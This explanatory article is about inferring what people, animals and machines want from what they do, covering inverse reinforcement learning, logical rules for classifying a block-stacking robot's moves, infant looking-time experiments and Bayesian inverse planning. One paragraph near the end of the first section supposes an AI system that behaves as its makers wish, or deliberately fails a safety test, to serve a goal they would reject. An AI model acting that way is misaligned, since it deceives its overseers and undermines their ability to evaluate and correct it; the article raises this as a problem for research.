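# Inferring an Actor's Preferences and Goals from Observed Behaviour

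## What does an observer claim when it infers an attitude from behaviour?

Inferring preferences and goals from behaviour means working out what a person, an animal or a machine wants by watching what it does. Economists do it when they estimate what car buyers care about, psychologists when they study how children make sense of adults, and computer scientists when they build robots that learn a task from a demonstration. The *observer* is a person or a program that watches an *actor* behave and draws conclusions about the actor's *attitudes*. An attitude is the actor's stance towards an action or a state of the world, which may be desired, neutral or undesired, or rated on a finer numerical scale.

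Suppose a woman walks past a bakery every morning on her way to work and never goes in. A neighbour who has watched her for a month concludes that she dislikes the place. He may be right, but she may also be indifferent to it, short of money, or unaware that the shop is there. The last two are not attitudes, and they don't determine what her attitude is. Someone with no money to spare may still long for a pastry every morning. Her behaviour therefore fits a desire for what the bakery sells as well as it fits a strong dislike of it.

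The dislike that the neighbour ascribes to her is an *inferred attitude*. Whatever stance she has towards the bakery, regardless of what he concludes, is her *first-person attitude*. When he says "she dislikes it", he might be claiming any of three things about how the two attitudes are related, and some commit him to much more than others.

An observer who infers an attitude from behaviour claims at least that the attitude predicts the behaviour. If he says that a woman dislikes a bakery, he may mean only that treating her as someone who dislikes it correctly predicts that she will walk past it tomorrow. This commits him to nothing about her mind. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description helps predict what bears do, whether or not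 they have that belief.

The observer claims more than a forecast if he means that the behaviour is consistent with the attitude, so that a woman who disliked the bakery, and acted on her dislikes in the ordinary way, would have done what she did. This claim needs a *behavioural model*, an account of how attitudes turn into actions, which a bare forecast can do without. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that nobody can infer an objective from behaviour without assuming such a model. The claim is still modest, because the behaviour is also consistent with indifference, or with wanting to buy something but having no money. In *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2022) present software that learns an actor's attitudes by observation, and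 they claim only that the attitudes it learns are consistent with the behaviour.

The boldest claim is that she really has the attitude. It excludes the rival explanations, and it can be false even though every forecast came true. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that ascribes a love of smoking will predict this person very well and may still miss what he values. (What would make it true that someone "really" has a preference is a matter of dispute among philosophers, which a later section takes up.)

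Even seeing someone enter a café does not settle what she wanted. Evans and his co-authors describe a walker who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because it would tempt her. If the map also includes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers use a few technical terms to say more exactly what the observer infers. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including everything that bears on the choice, such as where the woman is and, if money matters, how much she has. An *action* is something she can do in that state. Outside the bakery, she can walk on or go in. We assume that once inside, she can only buy a pastry and eat it.

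A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If she had gone in on one morning in twenty, the neighbour would write down 0.95 for walking on and 0.05 for going in. She may not be choosing at random, however. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that an actor who always takes the best action can look random to an observer who sees only part of the state. The neighbour, for instance, might see the street but not what is in her purse.

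A policy records what the actor does and contains no attitudes. These come in with the *reward function*, which assigns to each state and action a number for how good it is for the actor in itself, apart from what follows. Let walking on have reward 0. Going in has reward −1, because the queue is tedious, and eating the pastry has reward 3. Since the pastry comes a step later than the queue, one more number is necessary, the *discount factor*, which lies between 0 and 1 and by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Writing γ for the discount factor, the total worth of going in is

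−1 + γ × 3.

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 1.7, more than the 0 for walking on, so a woman who takes the better option goes in. If she is very impatient and γ is 0.3, it comes to −0.1 and she walks past, although she likes pastries as much as before. If γ stays at 0.9 but the pastry is worth 1 instead of 3, the total is again −0.1 and she walks past. The neighbour, who sees only that she walks past, can't tell whether she is very impatient or only likes pastry a little.

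In everyday speech, "wants" can refer to several things that this vocabulary separates. A *goal* is a state that the actor is trying to reach, such as being at work by nine. The actor may end up in a different state. Someone who rattles a bakery's locked door ends up in the street, but nobody would infer that being there was her goal. Experimenters use such failures deliberately. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs' reactions to human intentions, explains that when an action succeeds, its goal and outcome coincide, so nobody can tell which one an observing animal or child is responding to.

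A *preference* is a ranking, such as a pastry before nothing and nothing before a queue. A *reward* also says how much each option is worth. A pastry worth 3 and a pastry worth 1 hold the same place in the woman's ranking, but with γ at 0.9 she queues only for the one worth 3. A single choice between two things reveals at most how the person ranks them. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* notes that a person will pick option A over option B whether A is twice or ten times as valuable to them. A goal is an especially simple kind of reward function, with a number at the target and zero elsewhere. In Rawat and Rust's chess example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the moves along the way are worth nothing.

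This also makes precise the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. In the patient woman's case, going in has a reward of −1 and a total worth of 1.7. She chooses to stand in the queue only for what comes after it. An observer who sees someone queue every day and concludes that they desire queueing for itself has mistaken a means for an end. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between how an agent values outcomes and how it values actions given their possible consequences. It adds that the value of an action can change with what the agent expects its partner in a game to do, while the agent's preferences stay fixed.

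An observer can test whether an actor wants something only as a means by removing the end and seeing whether the actor still pursues it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, which had to move across a grid to a target square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and a key elsewhere on the grid opened it. The model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a best route, 75% went towards the key.

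So the key was mostly a means to an end, but it is harder to say what it was in the remaining runs. Arghal and colleagues treat it as a distractor. A liking for the key itself would produce the same moves, and so would a lingering expectation that keys are useful, since the model's instructions had explained what keys and doors are for.

### Copying the actor or inferring what it wants

An observer can also copy behaviour without inferring any attitude. In *behavioural cloning*, a program takes records of states and the actions the actor took in them, and learns a policy that produces the same actions in the same states. Rawat and Rust note that the method needs no assumption that the actor's choices were good ones. A program that clones the woman's behaviour will walk past the bakery, but it can't be wrong about her tastes because it ascribes none to her. *Inverse reinforcement learning*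 (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the observed states and actions. The observer can then use that function to compute what to do or what to expect.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the difference between copying and inference with a robot car that has to cross a city quickly and has some example routes from an expert driver. If the car copies the expert, it may learn to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. By inferring the expert's preferences, it may instead learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere. Errors also accumulate when the car copies, because a small error takes it into a state slightly different from any in the examples, where it is more likely to err again, until it is deciding in situations for which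 it has no example.

The same thing happens in board games. A program that clones the moves of a very strong Go player may reach a kind of losing position that the player never got into. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) uses this case to argue for inferring what the player is trying to achieve, because a program with the goal of winning can learn by trial and error how to win from such a position, and may learn more about playing well than the recorded games contained.

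Young children sometimes copy an adult's exact movements and sometimes pursue only the adult's goal. According to research reviewed in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, they tend to copy the exact movements when the purpose of those movements is unclear. When an adult switches on a light with her head because her hands are full, infants tend to pursue the goal without copying the method, since the adult's reason for using her head does not apply to them.

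If conditions stay the same, copying an actor's behaviour takes less work and requires fewer assumptions than inferring an attitude from it. Observers accept the extra assumptions because they want to do things that copying does not allow.

One of these is to predict what the actor will do in new circumstances. Suppose the bakery halves its prices. A woman who was short of money may now go in, one who dislikes the place will not, and one who has never noticed it will keep walking past until someone points it out. Before the price cut, all three explanations led to the same forecast. Economists face this problem on a larger scale. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from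 their behaviour under the existing tax, then used those estimates to compute how they would behave under other taxes. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the accuracy of the estimated preferences. Gillingham and colleagues found that taxing new cars less and petrol more would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Knowing what an actor wants is also not always enough to predict its choices, because they depend on its beliefs too. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that aims at the best average outcome and knows exactly what each treatment does for the patients it has seen. Observers who have watched all its decisions and their results want to predict what it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that the AI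 could hold. Both match everything anyone has observed, but they lead to different treatments for the new patients. In other cases the observations rule out some choices, so past behaviour can narrow down what the actor will do next but may not identify a single action.

Observers also infer attitudes in order to help. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a household robot can easily learn from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, and that it would be a mistake to make the robot want coffee too. The robot should attribute the desire to the person and act to satisfy it. Route planners already do something like this. Google used 110 million trips to infer travellers' preferences among routes, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used those preferences to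 recommend routes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a gain in route quality of 16 to 24%.

For a helper, though, accurate prediction may not be enough. A helper who relied on the best predictive model of the smoker would keep him supplied with cigarettes. Sometimes the actor also does not yet know their own preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommender that treated her early choices as her settled preferences would keep offering her the kinds of films she was about to give up.

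Finally, an observer may want to judge what an actor is aiming at, which has become pressing with AI systems. Arghal and colleagues see two ways to go wrong. An agent that keeps failing to reach a target may be unable to reach it, and an observer who concludes that it has no such goal repeats the neighbour's mistake about the woman with no money. The more worrying error can arise when a system has a goal that its makers would reject. It may behave just as they wish, or fail a safety test, because doing so serves that goal. Its good behaviour will then remain consistent with good aims for as long as the system has a reason to keep it up.

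## How can an observer sort actions and states into desired, neutral and undesired?

An observer can describe an actor's attitudes without numbers. It may be enough to know what the actor wants, what it would rather avoid and what it doesn't care about. In their 2022 paper on describing observed behaviour, Botelho and colleagues use a few logical rules to sort actions and facts into these three classes. Their observer is a program that doesn't need a list of the actor's possible goals, unlike Bayesian inverse planning, a better-known method that works out which goal on such a list is the most probable.

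The rules grew out of *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, in which Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) had one part of an artificial agent discover the agent's goals by watching another part carry out a task. They revised that paper in 2019, and Botelho calls the 2022 paper a substantial continuation of it. In the 2022 paper, the observer may also watch someone else, such as a person using a computer.

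### Learning goals from how runs end

The observer works from a set of *runs*, each of which records one performance of a task: the starting state, the first action, the state that followed, and so on to the end. Each state is a set of *propositions*, single facts such as "block A is on block B". The actor can't be trying to bring about a proposition that holds in every state of every run, such as "A is a block", so the observer sets these propositions aside and sorts the remaining ones, along with the actions.

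Botelho and colleagues assume that each run ends when the actor has achieved what it wanted. If so, the actor's goals hold at the end of every run, and the observer can look for them in what all the endings have in common. Write Fᵢ for the set of changeable propositions that hold in the last state of run i. After n runs, the inferred goal is

G = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ,

where ∩ keeps only the members that the sets share.

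The woman who walks past the bakery on her way to work arrives on Monday with a wet umbrella and a newspaper, on Tuesday with only the newspaper, and on Wednesday with neither. An observer who counts only what is true on all three mornings as a possible goal can rule out the umbrella and the newspaper and keep "she is at her desk". But the observer would also keep "it is past nine o'clock", which is true whenever she arrives and which she may well regret.

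After a single run, everything true at the end counts as a goal, and further runs can only shorten that list. The observer therefore needs runs whose endings differ in whatever the actor does not care about. The method also misses either-or goals. If someone goes out for tea or coffee and is happy with whichever is ready first, some runs end with tea and others with coffee, so comparing them removes both from the list.

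### The rules for everything else

To classify an action, the observer must know what the action does. It compares the state before with the state after. Pos(a) is the set of propositions that become true when the actor performs action a, and Neg(a) is the set of those that stop being true. The observer also learns the *preconditions* of an action, which are the changeable propositions that held every time the actor performed it. The rest follows from these rules, in which p stands for a proposition, a for an action and e or x for either:

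| Class | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Desired proposition | It is one of the goals. | p ∈ G ⇒ Desired(p) |
| Undesired proposition | It prevents something desired from ever occurring later. | Desired(e) and Prevents(p, e), for some e ⇒ Undesired(p) |
| Desired action | It brings about something desired, brings about nothing undesired and destroys nothing desired. | Some p ∈ Pos(a) is desired, no p ∈ Pos(a) is undesired, no p ∈ Neg(a) is desired ⇒ Desired(a) |
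| Undesired action | It brings about something undesired. | Some p ∈ Pos(a) is undesired ⇒ Undesired(a) |
| Neutral | It is neither desired nor undesired. | not Desired(x) and not Undesired(x) ⇒ Neutral(x) |

Actions and states that the observer classifies as neither desired nor undesired are neutral. An action can fall into this category because the actor is indifferent to it, or merely because none of the other rules applied.

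Classifying actions and states as undesired depends on the relation Prevents(p, e), which means that once p has been true, e will not occur later in the run. The observer learns this relation in two stages. It first collects every pair of propositions (p, e) for which e never occurred after p. Some of these pairs reflect how the world works. For example, a person who is 20 will never later be 10. Others reflect what the actor is able to do, such as when a cook cannot make a smashed egg intact again. But a pair may also be collected only because the actor, given its goals, never had a reason to bring about e after p.

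In the second stage, the observer removes the pairs that exist only because the actor had no reason to go from the first proposition to the second. For each pair, it tries to plan a sequence of the actor's own actions that leads from a state with the first proposition to a state with the second. If it finds a plan, the actor could have made that change but didn't, so the observer deletes the pair. Otherwise it would wrongly treat the change as impossible. The observer then uses the remaining pairs to work out what prevents an action. For example, a smashed egg can't be smashed again, because the action requires an intact egg and a smashed egg can't become intact.

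### A robot that stacks blocks

Botelho and colleagues tried the rules on a toy problem. There are three blocks, A, B and C, and four positions on a table, P1 to P4. A robot moves one block at a time. It can only pick up a block that has nothing on it, and can only put it down on a free position or on top of a free block. Its task is to build a stack with A on B and B on C, anywhere on the table. The robot did this from every possible starting arrangement, of which there are 120. (In 24 of them all the blocks stand on the table, in 72 one block stands on another, and in 24 they already form a single pile.)

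The observer inferred three goals from the 120 endings: On(A, B), On(B, C) and Clear(A) (nothing is on top of A). The stacks ended up at different places on the table, so no position counted as a goal. The observer classed the other 22 changeable propositions as neutral.

The robot made 47 different moves, such as Move(A, P1, B), which takes block A from position P1 and puts it on block B. The observer classified 16 of them as desired. Five of these put A on B, from either C or one of the four positions, and another five put B on C. The other six take a block off A, which makes Clear(A) true. The observer classified the remaining 31 moves as neutral, including those that move A from one position to another or take C off B.

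The observer classified nothing as undesired and left many possible moves unclassified. The rules of this world permit 90 different moves, but the observer sorts only those it has seen. Botelho and colleagues mention Move(C, A, B), which the robot never made but which would count as desired because it clears A. That move would also put C on top of B, the reverse of their order in the finished stack. The same problem arises with the woman who never enters the bakery. The observer has not seen her go in, so it would ascribe no attitude to that action, not even a neutral one, and could not tell the neighbour whether she dislikes the place.

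The sorting of the moves the robot made is also open to question, starting with Clear(A). In a world with three blocks, once A is on B and B is on C, no block is left to put on A. Clear(A) therefore holds at the end of every run whether or not it matters to the robot, just as it is always past nine when the woman reaches her desk. Botelho and colleagues concede in the earlier paper that Clear(A) may be a mere necessity, and that they have not solved the problem. If it is, six of the sixteen desired moves become neutral, because only Clear(A) made them desired, which leaves ten desired and 37 neutral.

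They suggest that the observer could treat some goals as suspect, such as those that are also preconditions of actions that achieve other goals, and test them with experiments. Clear(A) is one such goal, because the robot can't put A on B while something is on A. Rearranging three blocks would not test this goal, because no block is left to cover A when the stack is complete. The experimenter would have to put a fourth block on the finished stack and see whether the robot takes it off.

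The rules also, oddly, count moving A off B as neutral. The move can't be desired because it undoes one of the robot's goals. But it isn't undesired either, because an undesired action must bring about something that makes a goal permanently unreachable, and the robot can always put A back. Undoing half the work is therefore in the same class as sliding a block from one free position to another. People would usually call a setback undesired even if they could recover from it.

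### Moves that perplex the observer

Botelho and colleagues handle setbacks differently. Their observer sorts kinds of action, but it also flags particular actions in particular runs as perplexing. An action is perplexing if it takes the actor from a better state to a worse one, as judged by what they call ideality principles, which are conditions the behaviour should meet for the actor to reach its goals.

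In the test they used two sorts of principle. One is that a desired proposition should come true. The other concerns order: B must be on C before A goes on B. The observer had learned this order from the runs. In each of them, either both propositions held at the start or B was on C at some moment before A came to be on B. In any state, a principle has one of four degrees of satisfaction:

fulfilled > indifferent > not fulfilled > prevented.

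Only the principle about order can be indifferent, which means that the question of order has not come up, for instance because A is not yet on B. A principle is prevented if the actor can no longer satisfy it. An action is perplexing if it makes a fulfilled or indifferent principle unfulfilled, or if it prevents a principle that the actor could still have satisfied.

The observer then looks for a justification, and accepts one if the action served another principle that was at least as important and not yet fulfilled. The action counts as serving that principle only if it was the first step of a shortest route to fulfilling it and the actor then followed that route.

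In the run that both papers describe, A starts on C, and B stands by itself at P1. The robot takes four moves:

| Move | What it does | Class | Perplexing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move(A, C, B) | Puts A on B before B is on C | Desired | Yes, without justification |
| Move(A, B, P2) | Takes A off B again | Neutral | Yes, but justified |
| Move(B, P1, C) | Puts B on C | Desired | No |
| Move(A, P2, B) | Completes the stack | Desired | No |

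The second move is perplexing because it takes A off B, where the robot wants it. The observer finds two justifications for the move. B can't move while A is on top of it, and taking A off is the first step of the shortest way to get B onto C. It is also the first step of the shortest way to put the blocks on in the right order.

It finds none for the first move, which Botelho and colleagues call "absolutely misplaced". The robot would have saved a move by putting A directly on a free position. Yet Move(A, C, B) is on the list of desired actions because it makes On(A, B) true. In any run, B is not on C while A is, so moving A from C to B puts A on B too early, and the robot has to take it off again. The classes therefore label a useless move as desired and the move that undoes it as neutral.

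The rules go wrong here because they judge an action by its immediate effects. Section 1 distinguished an action's value in itself from its value given what follows. An action that achieves a goal can still make the rest of the task longer, and an action that achieves no goal can be a necessary step towards one. The observer does keep track of such steps. In the earlier paper, it notes that taking A off B left B free, and that the robot then used this to move B. But the observer doesn't use that record to decide which actions are desired.

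Perplexity repairs some of this but adds its own assumptions. Which justifications the observer accepts depends on how the principles are ranked, and Botelho and colleagues set that ranking arbitrarily instead of learning it from the robot, with the right order of stacking above any single goal. The observer also never doubts the goals it has inferred because of a perplexing move. A human who saw the robot put A on B too early might wonder whether it was building some other stack. This observer has already fixed the goals from the endings, so it can only conclude that the robot made a mistake.

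That conclusion was correct and useful in this case. Botelho and colleagues gave a planning program the inferred goals and the learned effects of the moves, and it stacked the blocks without the detour that a program copying the robot would have repeated.

### Why nothing came out undesired

To show that their rule for undesired things worked, Botelho and colleagues had to add a made-up proposition to the records. This proposition prevented On(A, B), and the observer classified it as undesired. The robot can get from any arrangement of the blocks to any other, so none of the real propositions prevents another. Without the made-up one, the observer would have found nothing undesired.

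A world where some mistakes can't be undone would not have helped much, because every run is assumed to succeed. Suppose a proposition p rules out a goal g, as dropping a vase rules out delivering it intact. If p occurred before the end of a run, g could not hold at the end, and the run would fail. The observer sees only successful runs, so it never sees p early in a record and can't class it as undesired. If a proposition does occur early in a successful run, g occurs after it, so that proposition does not prevent g. The same applies to the made-up proposition, because the observer could learn that it prevents On(A, B) only if On(A, B) never followed it in the records.

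The rule also counts a proposition as undesired if it prevents a desired action, and successful runs can contain such propositions. This makes the rules contradict themselves for any action that achieves a goal and can be done only once. For example, if a cook's only goal is a smashed egg, smashing the egg achieves it and should be a desired action. But a smashed egg can't be smashed again, so it prevents a desired action and is therefore undesired. An action that brings about something undesired can't be desired, so smashing isn't desired. But then the smashed egg no longer prevents a desired action, so it isn't undesired, and smashing counts as desired after all. The problem didn't arise in the test because the robot can repeat all its moves.

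An observer can learn what an actor avoids from its successful runs by also considering what the actor could have done instead. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does this for simulated robots. The actor tries to maximise its total reward, the sum of r(xₜ, uₜ) over time, while keeping c(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0 at every step. Here xₜ is the state at time t, uₜ is the action, and c is a constraint that the observer does not know. The observer sees only safe runs.

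The observer first learns from these runs how actions change the state. It then uses this knowledge to compute paths close to the observed ones that would have earned more reward. Since the observer assumes the actor is good at earning reward, it infers that something kept the actor off those paths and treats them as examples of what is forbidden. It also uses a condition from optimisation theory: where a small change of course would have raised the reward, the actor must have been at the edge of the forbidden region, and the change would have taken it across. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that work from recorded data, even though those methods also had runs that might break the constraint.

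Sorting actions and states this way takes knowledge that the observer of the blocks did not have. In their main setting, Zhang and colleagues give the observer the reward function, so it knows what the actor wants and has to infer only what the actor avoids. They also assume that no small change to the actor's path would have been both permitted and better. The block-stacking robot violates this assumption. An observer who thought its four-move run was the best it could do would notice that moving A from C to P2 saves a move, and would wrongly conclude that something forbade this, when the robot was just badly programmed. Even when an observer correctly infers that an actor avoids a place, the actor may do so because it dislikes the place or because it has orders to stay away.

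### What the observer must be given

Botelho and colleagues stress that their observer needs no prior knowledge of the world it watches. However, they assume that it has perfect access to everything relevant in each state, that every action always has the same effects, and that the observer can tell when a run is over. They mean to relax these simplifications. They regard two other requirements as major drawbacks. All runs must succeed, and the observer must see the task done from every possible starting point. Three blocks allow 120 starting points, but many real tasks have far too many to go through.

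They say less about a further requirement. The observer compares the endings of runs "with the same purpose", so somebody must already have sorted the runs by purpose. This is trivial for a robot that has only one task. But a person's day does not come divided into tasks, and an observer who could divide it correctly would already know a lot about what the person wants. If the neighbour mixed the woman's walks to work with her walks to the park, the endings would have little in common and her goals would disappear from the list.

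Botelho and colleagues warn that, even when all these conditions hold, it is "impossible to ensure" that the attitudes the observer learns are the actor's first-person attitudes. In their own robot, for example, the part that moves the blocks follows its program with no sense of goals, according to their earlier paper. The observer's description, that the robot wants A on B and B on C, fits all 120 runs and was good enough to plan better ones, but the part that did the stacking contains no representation of that goal.

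## How do people infer goals from actions, and can a program do the same?

The observer of the block-stacking robot needed 120 complete and successful runs to identify the robot's goals, but people need far less. If a stranger stops at a front door and pats their pockets, most of us know they are looking for their keys, even though they haven't found them yet and may not. Psychologists have found the beginnings of this ability in babies who can't yet walk or talk. Computer scientists have built programs that infer goals in a similar way, and have tested some of them on the tasks psychologists gave the babies.

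### What infants expect of an actor

Babies can't report what they think an actor wants, so experimenters measure how long babies look at events. They show a baby much the same event several times, then change it in different ways. If the baby looks longer at one new event than at another, the experimenters conclude that the baby expected the one it looked at for less time.

Amanda Woodward (1998) ran an experiment that *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) calls seminal. She showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached left for a ball and ignored a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. In one test the hand reached left again and took the bear, and in the other it reached right for the ball. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the bear, although that movement was familiar. They seem to have expected the hand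 to go for the same object rather than the same place. The effect was weaker at five months, and nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object the size of an arm touched the toy.

The hand would also have gone to the ball every time if it had been avoiding the bear, so the display does not show whether the ball is desired or the bear undesired. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers have studied only approach goals in infants, and have usually assumed that infants see such a choice as approaching one object rather than avoiding the other.

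Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants also expect an actor to choose a sensible way to reach a goal. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to get to a big circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the pointless jump, though they had seen the same movement many times. An observer who had only learned to copy the circle would have expected another jump. Infants who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start formed no expectation about what it would do next. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds, in a sample of 60, expected an actor to take the most efficient route around an obstacle the infants had not seen before.

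If infants expect actors to save effort, they could also use effort to judge how much an actor wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested this with a cartoon circle and two targets, a square and a triangle. To reach the square, the circle jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a high one. The infants therefore saw it reach each target equally often and give up on each equally often. An observer who compares efforts can still work out that

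low cost < worth of the square < medium cost < worth of the triangle < high cost.

At the test, both targets stood on level ground at the same distance, and the circle went to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the square. Since a higher jump is also longer and faster, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and then with gaps of different width:

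| Obstacle | Infants | Average look when the circle chose the square | Average look when it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Neither height, distance nor speed alone explains all three results, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the infants were tracking something more general, such as effort.

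The experimenters here are also inferring a state of mind from behaviour, and critics have long suspected that babies simply look at whatever is visually new, or that the results are noise from small samples. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of how 1,899 infants reason about objects and actions. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. They also looked longer at events that were only visually new, by about as much, but different factors predicted the two effects. Age predicted only the effect of unexpected events, while the effect of visual novelty was the only one that was larger in studies that let the babies get bored beforehand. Surprise therefore seems to be more than a response to new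 sights. The effect is small, however, and one of two tests for publication bias suggested that journals had favoured studies that found it.

### Planning in reverse

An infant who expects the circle to go straight across seems to be working out what a sensible actor with that goal would do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) expresses this idea mathematically. In *Bayesian inverse planning*, the observer works backwards from the actions, asking which goal would have made them a sensible plan, whereas a planner computes actions from a goal.

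The observer begins with a list of possible goals and a *prior*, the probability it gives to each goal before seeing anything. Next, for each goal, it uses a planner to compute how likely an actor with that goal would be to take each action. A perfect planner would always take the best one, but people make mistakes, so the observer usually assumes *softmax choice*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely and worse ones still occur. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the actor can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues well towards goal g. Then

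P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the actor. The number β says how reliably the actor picks the best action. If β is 0 it acts at random, and the larger β is, the fewer mistakes it makes. Finally, *Bayes' rule* combines the prior with these probabilities. After two actions,

P(g | a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g),

and the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all the goals.

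Suppose the streets form a grid, and the neighbour sees the woman leave home on a Saturday. He thinks she is going to either the post office, three blocks east, or the library, one block east and two blocks north, with equal probability. Each block has a reward of −1, so Q is minus the total number of blocks she will walk. She can go in any of four directions at each corner, and β is 1.

She first goes east. If she wants the post office, she will walk 3 blocks in total by starting east and 5 by starting in any other direction, so the probability of east is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.71. If she wants the library, she will walk 3 blocks by starting either east or north and 5 by starting in either of the other directions, so the probability of east is e⁻³ / (2e⁻³ + 2e⁻⁵), or 0.44. Her first step is therefore slight evidence that she wants the post office. At the next corner she turns north, away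 from the post office and directly towards the library.

| | Post office | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of going east | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| After the first step | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability of then going north | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| After the second step | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The neighbour is now 82% sure that she is going to the library, though she still has a block to walk and more than one goal could explain each choice she has made. How sure he should be depends on β and on the probabilities he started with. With β at 2, he would be 97% sure, because he would think her less likely to turn north by mistake. If he had started out 90% sure that she was going to the post office, he would still be 66% sure of it.

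This observer can work from part of a single run and can treat a wrong move as a mistake. The observer of the blocks could do neither when it inferred goals. But this observer needs a list of possible goals. If the woman is on her way to a park beyond the library and the park is not on the list, more steps north will make the neighbour more certain that she is going to the library.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments in which people watched an animated figure move through a simple maze and judged where it was heading. In one of the models they compared, the figure kept a single goal, while in others it could change goals or pass through an intermediate goal on the way. The models' inferences could predict people's judgements well, though the best assumption about goals varied with the task. Baker and colleagues took this as quantitative evidence that people infer goals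 in an approximately rational way, at least in displays this simple. An earlier paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested the judgements people make both during a movement and when looking back on it. These can differ, as the neighbour's did between the first corner and the second.

### Costs, rewards and beliefs

In the street example the woman either wants to get to the library or she doesn't. The infants who watched the circle also judged how much it wanted each target. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such judgements as a *naive utility calculus*. They propose that ordinary observers, without knowing any economics, assume that people choose the action with the greatest utility, and that utility is reward minus cost. Liu and colleagues write it as

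U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A),

where R(S) is the reward of reaching state S and C(A) is the cost of action A. The observer inverts this in the same way as before:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C).

An observer learns more about what an actor wants from an action that takes a lot of effort than from one that takes little. Liu and colleagues remark that a person who takes an apple within arm's reach may prefer a banana, but not enough to go and buy one. Reaching for the apple shows only that it was worth the effort of stretching out an arm. Someone who walks across town for an apple must want it a good deal more.

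The formula has both R and C on the left because the observer may be unsure of either. The cost of an action depends on who performs it, so a steep climb is weaker evidence of desire in a mountaineer than in someone with a bad knee. A refusal can also have two explanations. The circle may turn back from a barrier because it doesn't much want the target or because jumping is hard for it. The infants in Liu and colleagues' experiments could tell these explanations apart because the circle had jumped the same medium barrier for the other target. The neighbour has no such comparison for the woman and the bakery.

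Liu and colleagues also applied several computational models to their own results and to earlier infant studies. Only the model with general costs and rewards accounted for all the findings. Models that used only costs, only rewards, or particular cues such as path length each left some findings unexplained.

An actor's behaviour also depends on what it believes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning so that the observer jointly infers what the actor believes, wants and can see. People watched a cartoon figure look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the area, but it has only two parking places, and a building hides one of them from the figure. In one scene, the figure can see a Korean truck but walks past it and round the building. It finds a Lebanese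 truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

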